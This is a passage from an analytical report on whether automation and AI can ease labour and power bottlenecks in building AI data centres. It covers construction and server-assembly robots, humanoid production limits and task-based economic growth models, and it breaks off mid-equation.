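Better software can also free capacity in existing data centres. Google reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to code and automatic tests select the best, had improved how Google assigns jobs to its computers. The new method had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made an important piece of code for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. These are Google's own figures, and outsiders cannot inspect its data centres to check them.

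A gain of 0.7% is equivalent to 7 megawatts of new capacity for every gigawatt of data centres. By the earlier count, building that much would take about 1,000 to 2,500 worker-years, and the developer would have to wait for chips and power. A software change can reach existing machines in days. But a better schedule can only recover idle capacity, so Google cannot keep repeating the same gain.

AI can also free power for chips by making cooling more efficient. In 2016 Google said that AI from its DeepMind laboratory had cut the energy used for cooling at one data centre by up to 40%, and the site's overhead, meaning all power that does not reach the computers, by 15%. Overhead at Google's data centres was then only about 12% of the power the computers used. A 15% cut would therefore free less than 2% of that power for more chips, though less efficient operators could gain more.

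The existing grid can also serve more data centres if they use less power at peak hours, or if their owners pay other customers to use less. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists the utility Portland General Electric's investment in AI that makes demand more flexible, so that data centres can connect sooner. Google has made some of its own data centres flexible, but its head of data centre energy told Lutz (2026, *Google to fund 100-MW virtual power plant*) that paying other customers is often faster and cheaper.

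Google is doing this through Voltus, a company that runs virtual power plants, which are networks of homes and businesses where software can control electricity use. They began in June with a target of 100 megawatts in PJM's region and raised it in October to more than one gigawatt (Howland, 2026, *Google supersizes PJM virtual power plant to more than 1 GW*). PJM expects data centres and other large users to add 30 to 34 gigawatts of demand by the early 2030s (St. John, 2026, *Google plans big virtual power plant in energy-strapped PJM grid*). If Google and Voltus reach their target, they will offset about 3% of that.

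AI may have contributed little, since Voltus has been paying customers to reduce demand for nearly a decade. The arrangement can still let a data centre open sooner if the site is waiting for enough generating capacity at peak hours, but not if its substation is still waiting for a transformer.

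## Can machines do the manual work?

By late 2026, machines did much of the digging and heavy lifting for AI infrastructure, usually with a person at the controls. People still did almost all the wiring, pipe fitting and final connections. Robots can now plug in cables and fasten parts inside AI servers, but they fail too often for mass production. Better robots would reduce the human labour needed for each new data centre. In the earlier model, halving that labour doubles the reproduction number, R.

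### What machines do on a building site

Automation has reached some of these jobs much sooner than others:

| Task | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Earthmoving | Satellite guidance, a standard product, keeps bulldozer blades at the planned height. Excavators that dig without a driver are in trials and early commercial use. | Drive most machines, survey the ground, dig around buried pipes |
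| Piling | Robotic pile drivers are on sale for solar farms, which need thousands of similar piles in rows. | Operate most rigs for building foundations |
| Structural steel | Machines cut, drill and weld beams in workshops. | Guide beams from the crane and bolt them together |
| Conduit and cable | Some commercial robots drill ceiling holes for supports, and winches pull heavy cable. | Route the conduit and connect the cable ends |
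| Pipework | Machines weld pipe sections in workshops. | Fit, join and insulate pipes on site |
| Server installation | Robots assemble some server equipment in factory trials. | Move racks into place and connect power, cooling and networks |
| Testing | Software runs many of the tests and records the results. | Attach instruments, find faults and repair them |

Machines do best on open ground, where they can repeat one operation many times. They help least in the trades where workers are scarcest. A driverless excavator, for example, frees its operator but doesn't ease a shortage of electricians.

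The labour saved also depends on how many excavators each person can supervise. A contractor saves no labour if every excavator needs its own supervisor, but needs four fewer workers if one supervisor can watch five. Contractors rarely publish this ratio, so it is hard to tell how much labour autonomous excavators save.

Maximo, a robot from the American power company AES, lifts solar panels and attaches them to their supports. AES promised that it would install panels in half the time and at half the cost, and help to build up to 5 gigawatts over three years. Maximo had installed about 10 megawatts by August 2024 and was then on course for 100 megawatts by the end of 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *more solar power 2x faster with maximo robots* (2026). That would be rapid growth, but 100 megawatts is only 2% of 5 gigawatts.

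Some of this work directly supports AI infrastructure. AES is building 1,000 megawatts of solar power at Bellefield in California, partly for Amazon's data centres. Mike Oitzman of The Robot Report writes that Maximo was installing about 15% of the second phase. Human crews were presumably installing the rest.

Even if Maximo works as well as AES promises, it speeds up only one step. If attaching panels took a quarter of the labour on a solar farm, halving that time would cut total labour by an eighth. People would still have to wire the panels together and connect them to the grid. Because the robot does the heaviest lifting, it might also allow some older workers to put off retirement.

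### Robots that assemble AI servers

The Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn makes more than 40% of the world's AI servers. In 2025, it planned to use humanoid robots at a new server plant in Houston, but it was unclear which type or how many, according to All About Industries' *Humanoid Robots are Set to Assemble Nvidia's GB300 Servers in the USA*. By 2026, Nvidia was describing wheeled humanoids that picked up and placed parts and tightened screws in Foxconn's factories, but it did not say how many there were.

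Legs are of little use on a flat factory floor, and Foxconn seems to have become less committed to humanoid robots. Liao (2026) reports in *Foxconn charts its own path beyond humanoid robot hype* that the company gave robots less attention at its 2026 technology event than the year before and promoted several types besides two-legged humanoids.

The most detailed performance figures come from robots that Nvidia and Foxconn are training to assemble test trays, which Nvidia uses to check its GB300 racks of AI chips before shipping them. In one task, the robots pick up a busbar, a metal strip that carries power, and screw it down at 16 points. They succeed more than 95% of the time and take 160 seconds, according to ServerNews' *«Машины, которые делают машины»* (2026). Nvidia's targets are 99.5% and 124 seconds.

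In another job, the robots plug in four cables per tray, with very little room for error. They succeed 90% to 95% of the time and average 40 seconds per cable, while the target is 72 seconds for all four. If the success rate applies to each cable separately, they get all four right on 66% to 81% of trays. ServerNews reports that the technology is not ready for wide use, partly because the robots' arms still have trouble working together.

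A 95% success rate could still save a lot of labour if failures were harmless. Suppose a person needs five minutes to fix each failed busbar. At its current speed, a robot would fail about once an hour, so one attendant could look after roughly ten robots. At Nvidia's targets, it would fail about once every seven hours, and one attendant could look after about 80. But a failure may damage expensive hardware or stop the production line, which is probably one reason Nvidia's target is so high.

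Retrying failed attempts could close much of the gap. If a robot noticed every failure, caused no damage and had the same 95% chance on a second attempt, its success rate would rise to 99.75%, and the average time would increase by only eight seconds. The harder part is probably noticing a crooked screw before it does any damage.

### Less work to automate

Companies can also reduce manual work on site by moving it into a factory, where conditions are predictable and jobs repeat. In October, Nvidia announced DSX POD, a standard design for AI data centre equipment. The company projects that installation could take as little as 14 days at a prepared site, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Says AI Factory Deployment Could Take As Little As 14 Days* (2026). This excludes preparing the site, and much of the time needed for a data centre goes into the building, power and cooling.

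Factory-built modules still require labour, but a factory can hire people far from the crowded data centre regions and train many of them in weeks. It can also add robots more easily than a building site can.

A better design can remove the need for a task, whether a person or a robot would have done it. In the compute tray for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips after GB300, a central connector replaces dozens of cables. Fast Company Middle East reports that only two cables remain, one for power and one for the network. If Nvidia simplifies its test trays in the same way, the robots will have fewer cables to plug in by the time they can do it reliably.

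### Why changing surroundings are hard for robots

A robot in a car plant can make the same weld thousands of times because each car arrives in almost exactly the same position. Engineers program the movement once and spread the cost over all those cars. But an electrician's surroundings change every day. Other trades leave ladders and pipes in the way, the drawings do not quite match the building, and thick cables spring back when bent. Electricians adjust to all this by sight and touch. Programming a conventional robot for every such situation would cost far more than paying the electrician.

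The same problem can occur inside a factory. Nvidia changes its test trays so often, and needs so few of them, that a production line with fixed movements would not be worth building.

Robots have also had less data to learn from than language models, which could train on text people had already written. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, 2025) points out that hardly anyone had recorded the movements and forces involved in skilled manual work, and that collecting such data is expensive.

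Recent robot-control models learn from examples, so engineers no longer have to program each movement. Nvidia introduced one of them, GR00T 2, in November 2026. This "world action model" predicts how a robot's movements will change its surroundings. Its training data included 100,000 hours of first-person recordings of human activity. In *Practice Makes Precise*, on Nvidia's blog, Docca (2026) reports that the model succeeded in an average of 71% of attempts across 50 tasks after one demonstration of each, and 95% after five. With no demonstrations, it completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once, though a robot that succeeds once may still fail most of the time.

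If five demonstrations are enough, setting up a robot could be worthwhile for a job that lasts only a week. That was rarely true when engineers had to program every movement. Foxconn is applying GR00T 2 to server manufacturing, and a company called MicroAGI is using it to swap network cables. However, these are Nvidia's own results, and such tasks are much more predictable than fitting out a half-finished building.

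### Was hardware ever the obstacle?

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that robots have had good hardware but lacked good control. Binder expects that an AI able to do all remote office work could also operate robots, because some of that work already requires spatial reasoning and real-time control.

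Much of Binder's evidence comes from machines under human control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, simple artificial hands with two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Current robots can fold laundry and assemble boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

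This evidence counts strongly against the idea that robots need perfect copies of human hands. But if existing hardware were good enough for most electrical work, contractors could already hire electricians in other states to operate robots on site. Binder answers that remote control is worth the money only where a person cannot go, since the employer has to pay for both the operator and the machine. That argument is less convincing for data centres, where electricians are scarce and delays are expensive. Remote-controlled electrical work has not become common, which suggests that the hardware is still too slow or clumsy, although licensing and safety rules may also discourage its use.

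The consultancy McKinsey is more doubtful about the hardware. Its *Humanoid robots* describes a wide gap between what pilot projects demonstrate and what is commercially viable at scale. Its *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* lists four requirements: much lower costs, better dexterity and mobility, sustained operation without breakdowns, and enough safety to work near people without a fence. Better control could help with dexterity and safety, but it cannot stop a gearbox from wearing out. Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, writes that robots "barely have the dexterity of a toddler", which could be due to poor control, poor hands or both.

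Binder's claim about cost is better supported. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Binder expects full-sized ones to cost tens of thousands of dollars once factories make as many of them as cars. A $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of work around the clock. If it worked at half a person's speed for 16 hours a day, it would pay for itself in about 18 weeks, not counting power and repairs.

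Todd estimates that a humanoid robot now costs about $100,000 and that perhaps 10,000 are made each year, and thinks it reasonable to assume that the cost falls 20% each time production doubles. At that rate, the cost would reach $30,000 after a little over five doublings, when production would be roughly 420,000 robots a year. But under Binder's assumptions, even a $100,000 robot would pay for itself within five months, so price matters much less than whether the robot can do the job reliably, and for how many years.

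### AI that directs people

AI could also make manual workers more productive without robots. Davidson and Hadshar imagine workers wearing phones or other sensors while an AI system watches, advises them in real time and coordinates their work. The system could also use the recordings to find better ways of running a whole factory. Because this requires only better software and cheap sensors, Davidson and Hadshar expect it before robots can run factories alone.

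Foxconn already uses a system from the company DeepHow that watches people assemble circuit boards for GB300 servers and checks that they follow the correct procedure. According to Nvidia, it helped raise first-pass yield, the share of boards that need no rework, by 3%. If that means an increase from, say, 90% to 93%, the share of boards needing rework fell by 30%, but the same workers produced only slightly more good boards.

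On building sites, AI might help most with training. If an AI system could check a beginner's wiring through a camera, each electrician might be able to supervise more apprentices, and more people freed from office work could enter the trade. No one seems to have measured this well yet. States would have to decide how far to trust such checks, since mistakes with high-voltage equipment can kill.

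### Could physical output rise tenfold?

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply gains of 2x from more productive workers, 3x from better-run firms and 2x from more manual workers, then round the result down from 12 to 10. They call the work a rough research note and say they are uncertain about it.

They base the factor for individual workers partly on the pay of American labourers, which ranges from $13 to $26 an hour. But pay also varies with local living costs and union membership. They also cite studies in which a firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average worker. AI could pass on what the best workers know, but part of the difference must come from strength, practice and steady hands. A doubling would require AI to raise the average worker to the level of the very best, or the best well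 beyond their current level.

The factor of 3 for firms has a similar basis, because top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Some of them have better equipment or more valuable products, which an AI manager could not quickly provide at other firms. They may also employ better workers, in which case multiplying the two factors counts part of the difference twice.

There is some evidence that AI improves planning. Foxconn says factory AI cut the labour needed for production scheduling by 25% (EconoTimes, *Foxconn Reports 2.48x Faster Training on DGX SuperPOD With DGX GB200 Systems*, 2026). If schedulers made up 2% of a factory's staff, this would save 0.5% of its labour. Better schedules might also keep machines and workers busy for more of the day, which could be worth much more, but the 25% figure does not measure that.

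The last factor assumes that many office workers switch to manual jobs. There are enough office workers to double the manual workforce, but the shortage of training places would limit growth in the skilled trades. New workers also need tools, machines and materials. If a 1% increase in workers raises output by 0.6% with the same equipment, doubling the workforce raises output by only 52%.

If AI achieved half of each proposed increase, the factors would be 1.5, 2 and 1.5, and output would be 4.5 times as high. Even this is probably optimistic for AI infrastructure over the next few years, because better instructions cannot speed up turbine deliveries unless turbine factories and their suppliers also improve. Much smaller gains would still be useful. If AI direction helped each electrician do 30% more work, building 50 gigawatts of data centres over five years would require about 7,000 electricians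 at a time instead of 9,000.

### How many robots could factories make?

If robots did become good enough, manufacturers would still have to make them in large numbers. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. They then ask how quickly output could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual tasks. Their growth estimates assume that people run the factories without help from the new robots.

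The scarcest components are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. A typical humanoid in their analysis needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones, along with other types. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. Either supply alone would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other machines used these reducers. Cameras, batteries and wiring are plentiful by comparison.

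Reducer makers can expand fairly easily, because they do not need the clean rooms that chip plants do. On current plans, Denain and Rivière expect enough reducers for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think output could grow 10 to 30 times by the end of 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and new factories open on schedule. They think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

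New robot factories can open in six to nine months in China but usually take two years or more elsewhere, although American companies could convert a car plant in six to ten months. Factories making 10 million humanoids a year would take roughly 40,000 construction workers to build and 40,000 to 120,000 staff to run. That staffing is only about 8 to 24 hours of factory labour per robot, not counting the labour in its components.

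Humanoid robot output is growing quickly from a very low level. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter, according to Yicai's *机构：2026年第三季度全球人形机器人出货量超1.6万台* (2026). Counts for the first half of the year differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists over 22,000 worldwide from Counterpoint, 19,100 from another firm, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance for Chinese manufacturers alone.

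On Counterpoint's figures, factories were shipping humanoids at a rate of about 64,000 a year in the third quarter. Output would have to double about every eight months to reach 5 million a year by the end of 2030, or every six and a half months to reach 15 million. Denain and Rivière found that output had recently been doubling every six months, but they doubt the trend will last, because most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing. The third quarter's growth is not much more encouraging about manual work, because Yicai reports that most of it came from robots that serve the public in places such as shops and amusement parks.

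American builders would also depend heavily on imported robots. Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). A trade dispute could therefore keep robots off American construction sites even if Chinese factories had plenty of them to sell.

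The building sites would not need very many robots. By the earlier count, the data centre growth that the IEA projects to 2030 would need about 220,000 people on site at a time, including those building power plants. Factories would take almost three and a half years to make that many humanoids at the third quarter's production rate, and less than two months at 1.5 million a year, though other industries would be buying robots too.

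Robots that could do an electrician's job might be harder to make than the typical humanoid in these estimates, which has fairly simple hands. Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators (motorised parts that produce movement) in each hand. Denain and Rivière warn that such designs could require three or more times as many reducers per robot. If each robot needed three times as many of every type, the current supply of reducers would limit production to fewer than 170,000 humanoids a year, down from 500,000.

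## What happens if some tasks still need people?

Suppose factories produce millions of robots that can dig, lift and assemble, but people still have to make the electrical connections. A shortage of electricians could then delay everything the robots build. How far output can grow depends on how easily other work can replace the tasks people still do, and on how many workers freed from other work can take up those tasks.

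### The ceiling on output

Economists study this with task models, in which production is a list of tasks and either people or machines can do each one. A contractor with a good enough robot can use it in place of an electrician. But pouring extra concrete can't make up for missing wiring, so the contractor still needs some of both kinds of work.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one task can take the place of another. If a task becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, and firms respond by using about 5% more of it relative to the other, σ is 0.5. When σ is 0, firms need tasks in fixed proportions. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and no amount of the others can make up for leaving it out. The standard formula is

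Y = (Σ aᵢXᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is total output, Xᵢ is the amount of task i and aᵢ is its weight. With σ = 0.5 and two groups of tasks, it can become

Y = 1 / (0.8/M + 0.2/H)

Here M is the amount of work on tasks that machines can do, and H is the amount on tasks that need people. Both start at 1, so output also starts at 1, and the human tasks make up a fifth of costs. Output rises to 3.6 if machines raise M to 10, and to 4.8 if they raise it to 100. Even with unlimited M, output can't pass 5 unless H increases.

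More generally, if human tasks start with a share h of costs and the labour on them is fixed, unlimited automation of everything else multiplies output by at most (1/h)^(σ/(1−σ)). For h = 0.2, the ceiling moves a great deal with σ:

| Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling with fixed labour on human tasks | Ceiling if all freed workers move into them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 10 |
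| 0.5 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.75 | 125 | 625 |
| 0.9 | about 2 million | about 10 million |
| 1 | none | none |

The last column assumes that a fifth of all workers did the human tasks at the start, and that the rest join them and are equally good at the work. H then rises to 5, which multiplies every ceiling by five. If only half of the freed workers can switch, H rises to 3, and the ceiling at σ = 0.5 is 15.

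### How low is the elasticity?

Jones and Tonetti (2026) use an elasticity of 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Most studies of how easily equipment as a whole replaces labour find an elasticity below 1. A review that Jones and Tonetti cite puts the average at 0.3, and two more recent papers give values between 0.4 and 0.7. These estimates include the effect of automating whole tasks, so Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still.

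Computing power has become vastly cheaper, and if it could easily replace other inputs, businesses should now spend a larger share of their income on it. That share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%. This is decent evidence that σ, the elasticity of substitution, is below 1 for computing, but it doesn't distinguish well between 0.2 and 0.5, and it has little bearing on wiring or pipework.

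The gain from automation depends heavily on the value of σ. With σ = 0.3, Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited automation of all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise output by only 18%. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a similar gain of 19%, but from a calculation in which cognitive work makes up half of all inputs. That result fits the formula if σ is 0.2. With the same share, the gain would be 35% at σ = 0.3, and output would double at σ = 0.5.

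These calculations also hold output on the remaining tasks fixed, so the people who used to do cognitive work add nothing after AI replaces them. That might be roughly right for the first year or two. Over a decade, some would find other work, and the gain would be larger.

### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti used the task model to work out how much automation has contributed to past growth. They looked at total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more workers and more equipment do not explain. In their model,

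productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × gap

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus gains from other sources such as better products. The gap is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs.

Automating a task does not immediately raise productivity, because a firm switches when the machine's cost has just fallen to match the worker's. Productivity rises later, as the machine keeps improving, while the worker would not have improved much.

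American private business productivity grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023, and capital received 35% of income. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the baseline was at most −0.1% a year and the gap at least 3.6 percentage points. Most of the growth therefore came from machines. In the other industries they studied, the gap was at least 3.2 points (agriculture) and as much as 9.5 (computers).

They also calculated that productivity growth in private business would have been at least 87% lower if machines had improved just as fast but taken over no new tasks after 1950. Improving machines that already do some tasks, such as combine harvesters, does little for an economy in which people still do all the typing and welding by hand.

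The weak point is the count of automated tasks. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took over each one. By this count, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. The economists call the measurement "heroic". If automation was actually half as fast, the minimum gap falls from 3.6 points to 0.1 for private business and becomes negative for software. Their January draft, which used a slightly different comparison, put the minimum across industries at 5 points, so the estimate may well change again. It seems safe to say that machines have improved faster than people, but how much faster is uncertain.

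### Projections of slow and fast growth

When Jones and Tonetti project their model forward, growth accelerates even if AI only continues past trends, because automation speeds up research and research makes further automation possible. The acceleration is slow because people still do some of the essential tasks, and Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve at these tasks by 0.5% a year.

The newest figures come from *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a set of slides from May. If past patterns continue, growth rises from 2% a year to 3% over several decades. In a faster projection, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have, and growth reaches 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. The March draft projected 6.1% and 9.6% for those years.

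The faster projection would be hard for the AI supply chain to meet. Chips may keep improving at that rate, but buyers now wait longer for transformers and gas turbines than they did a few years ago.

In the very long run, growth depends on whether machines eventually take over every task. If they do, growth explodes, before 2060 in the March draft's faster projection. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. But if past patterns continue, these futures look the same for the next 75 years, so growth statistics could be no help for decades in determining whether some tasks will always need people.

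The main objection is that robots will take over the human tasks much sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post, accepts much of the model but expects robots to match a typical human at general physical work around 2030. People would then do none of the tasks that growth requires, so σ between human and machine tasks would no longer matter. The post predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It also notes that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can learn many tasks.

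The criticism of the data is fair. The forecast for robots is weaker because it mostly extrapolates from AI's rapid progress on cognitive tests to physical work. On a factory bench, Foxconn's robots still fail in 5% to 10% of their attempts to plug in a cable.

Growth could also speed up before every task is automated. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Jones does not rule out an acceleration either, but thinks the vast majority of these "weak links" would have to be automated first.

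### When compute limits growth

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) examines what happens once AI can do every task, given enough compute. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing; otherwise, its value rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and moving goods. Supplementary work can stay the same size while the economy grows, and its price does not rise indefinitely. Arts and crafts, hospitality and customer support may be supplementary.

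The amount of any task done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the compute used on the task and α is the compute needed to replace one worker. As total compute grows, it eventually pays to use some of it on all bottleneck work. People may go on doing some of this work, but growth no longer depends on them. Human labour and compute simply add together, and output grows at the same rate as compute.

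In an economy with 100 units of compute and ten workers, each able to do the work of two units, total capacity would be 120 units and the workers would supply a sixth of it. If compute doubled, capacity would rise to 220 units and the workers' share would fall to an eleventh. Each worker would still earn the value of two units of compute, because that is what replacing them would cost.

Restrepo includes physical work by assuming that computers can control machines, and treats Q as a bundle of compute and energy where necessary. Q is then close to the automated capacity in the earlier model of the loop, but Restrepo assumes that it grows without limit and does not explain who builds it. If people still have to wire the data centres, a shortage of electricians slows the growth of Q, and the economy may take a long time to reach the stage that Restrepo describes.

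*Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), makes a related criticism and urges economists to model how compute is produced. Much of the past growth in compute came from better chips, which did not require more buildings or power. But the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. The kinds of chips AI uses have kept improving for longer, but Thompson and colleagues expect them to meet the same physical limits. More of the growth in compute would then have to come from building more data centres. The paper adds that scarce minerals and energy could limit output even if AI can do all the work.

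They think one of Restrepo's assumptions is stronger than necessary. Output could grow without limit even if AI did only some tasks, as long as those tasks were enough to sustain growth by themselves. An economy might grow this way without human athletes, but it would probably still need a person or machine to connect its power supply.

### Physical tasks that machines cannot afford, or cannot do

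*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* changes Restrepo's assumption about physical work by making α very high or infinite for some essential tasks, so people keep at least part of that work.

Growth can continue even if some tasks still need people. In the paper's main example, the elasticity between cognitive and physical work is 1, so output has no ceiling. If physical work accounts for half of output and only people can do it, their wages settle at half of all income. With a fixed workforce that gets no more productive, compute growth of 20% a year gives output growth of 10%. At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, the same fixed amount of physical work would eventually bring growth to a halt. Restrepo's term "bottleneck" therefore covers both tasks that cap total output and tasks that only become more and more expensive.

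The paper's timetable is not reliable. In its numerical example, machines take over physical work after about 92 years. But the example uses 10²² operations a year for the world's AI compute in 2025, when the estimate it cites is a rate per second. Correcting this cuts the 92 years to about six. The example also assumes the equivalent of only 500,000 workers, so six years isn't a useful forecast either. Even with enough compute, robots might still lack the dexterity to connect a cable.

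### One task in twenty

Binder argues that a few human tasks would slow the growth of an automated economy less than one might think, because the people freed from all other tasks could do them. If people must still do one task in 20, production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers. Binder expects that engineers will probably have learned how to automate the remaining tasks by then.

If five of 100 workers do the essential task and machines replace the other 95, moving all 95 to the essential task gives it 20 times as many workers. Output can then rise twentyfold even if σ is 0, meaning nothing else can substitute for that task. Binder is therefore cautious about substitution between tasks but optimistic about workers' ability to switch to the essential one.

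Jones and Tonetti consider almost the same case, in which machines never take over 5% of tasks. They get a much lower ceiling because they hold the labour on those tasks fixed. At σ = 0.3, their formula gives an increase of only 3.6 times, but the same model would give 72 times if all the freed workers moved into the remaining tasks. Much of the apparent disagreement between Binder and the economists comes from different assumptions about whether workers can move.

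If only a tenth of the 95 freed workers can learn the essential task, the number doing it rises from five to 14.5, and at σ = 0 output can grow to 2.9 times its original level. If one in a hundred can learn it, output can grow by 19%. Restrepo's model accounts for this by sorting people into skill groups that can each do only certain tasks. Training places, as well as ability, would limit how many workers could become electricians.

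Training also has to keep up with growth in output. If output doubled every year, as Binder calculates for a fully automated economy, it would reach 20 times its starting level in a little over four years, about as long as an apprentice electrician takes to qualify.

"One task in 20" is also ambiguous. By Jones and Tonetti's count, people did only about 19% of tasks in private business in 2023. If people must keep 5% of all tasks, the present workforce can put 3.8 times as much effort into them. The increase is twentyfold only if the tasks they keep make up a twentieth of the work people do today.

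Binder's argument also requires that fraction to stay at a twentieth, which is doubtful if the human tasks are in construction. Binder describes a fast-growing automated economy as making mostly machinery, materials, energy and factories, and expects investors to outbid everyone else for construction workers early in the boom. Such an economy would need far more building work for each unit of output than today's. If it needed three times as much of the human task per unit of output, 100 workers could support only 6.7 times the starting output.

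A rise in the price of human tasks is less of a problem for Binder. When σ is below 1, tasks that don't get cheaper take up a growing share of costs, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. Haircuts, for example, have become more expensive relative to televisions, though they take no more of the barber's time. Higher costs don't by themselves increase the number of workers needed, and they give firms a stronger reason to automate. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve as they gather data. In that model, automation spreads fast enough to outweigh the cost disease, and capital's share of income keeps rising.

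### Wiring a data centre

At CSIS's rate of about 900 electrician-years per gigawatt, 9,000 electricians can wire about 10 gigawatts of data centres a year. If electricians were already the limit and robots took over all the other work, in factories and on site, the same 9,000 people would still finish only about 10 gigawatts a year. For a given design, other work can hardly replace wiring (σ is close to 0), because servers can't run until someone connects the power.

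The robots would also free about 41,000 other workers on those sites. If all of them became electricians, the enlarged workforce could wire about 56 gigawatts a year, compared with about 15 if a tenth did. These figures leave out people freed from offices and factories, who are far more numerous but would compete for the same apprenticeships.

Electricians can also come from other building work. At $100,000 a year each, the electricians for one gigawatt of data centre capacity cost about $90 million, or 0.2% of the $44 billion that Epoch AI gives as a typical total. Tripling their pay would add only 0.4% to that total. Few builders of houses or hospitals could match such a raise, so data centres could employ a much larger share of electricians than they do now, and other construction would run short of electricians first.

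Over several years, engineers can also change the design to reduce wiring on site. If a new design halves the electricians' time per gigawatt, the same people can wire twice as much. A 30% gain in output per electrician, the figure considered earlier for AI direction, would equal about 50 years of improvement at the 0.5% a year that Jones and Tonetti assume. Better tools for the people who do the remaining task raise the ceiling directly, but a faster excavator doesn't raise it once those people are the limit.

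Jones and Tonetti list rewiring a renovated building among the tasks that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of the listed tasks that growth requires. Both are judgements, not based on tests of robot electricians. New data centres are probably easier to wire than old buildings, because there is nothing unexpected behind the walls and the same layout repeats from hall to hall.

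The expectation that robots will replace electricians could discourage people from training as electricians. In Restrepo's model, when technical progress sets the pace of automation, workers whose skills are still scarce may earn a large premium until a machine can do the last of their tasks, and then their wages drop suddenly. A school-leaver who expects this to happen to electricians in 2032 has less reason to begin an apprenticeship in 2027. If enough people decide against training and the robots arrive late, the shortage will be worse than if nobody had expected them.

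## How fast could a fully automated economy expand?

If machines could do every task in production, including physical work, the economy could probably double every one to three years with production methods that already exist. The first doubling would take longer, because today's economy makes too little machinery to grow that fast. These estimates assume full automation, so they aren't evidence about whether or when it will happen.

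### Why self-replicating machines change growth theory

In most growth models, firms can turn part of their output into more machines but not into more workers. Each new machine then has fewer people to run it and adds less output than the one before. Rich economies have kept growing because technology makes each worker about 2% more productive every year, as Trammell and Korinek explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), a review of the theory.

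This changes if a machine can fully replace a worker. Measured in machines, yearly output is then

Y = mK + hL

where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, h is what each worker produces, and m is how many machines one machine can build in a year. Suppose m is 0.5, the economy reinvests half its output, and 5% of machines wear out each year. Once machines produce nearly everything, their number grows by 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.20, or 20% a year. Growth continues at that rate without any new inventions. If better technology keeps raising m, growth accelerates.

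Some services may still need people, but that wouldn't necessarily stop machines from multiplying. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can build machines, while consumer goods and services still require human labour. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the consumer industries is 1, and capital accounts for a third of their costs, consumption grows a third as fast as the stock of machines, so 45% annual growth in machines would mean 15% annual growth in consumption. If the elasticity is below 1, consumption eventually grows only as fast as people become more productive, even though the machine-building industries keep expanding.

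Robots wouldn't have to become cheaper for this to happen. Wages rise as an economy grows, so a robot that costs too much today would eventually cost less than the workers it replaces. But this argument holds only if someone can build a robot that does all the work, at whatever price.

### Calculating the von Neumann growth rate

In the formula above, m is a single number, but real machines need steel, electricity, buildings and other machines. The von Neumann growth rate takes these needs into account. Let x be the list of every industry's yearly output. If nobody consumes anything, the economy uses all of it in three ways:

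x = Ax + Dx + gBx

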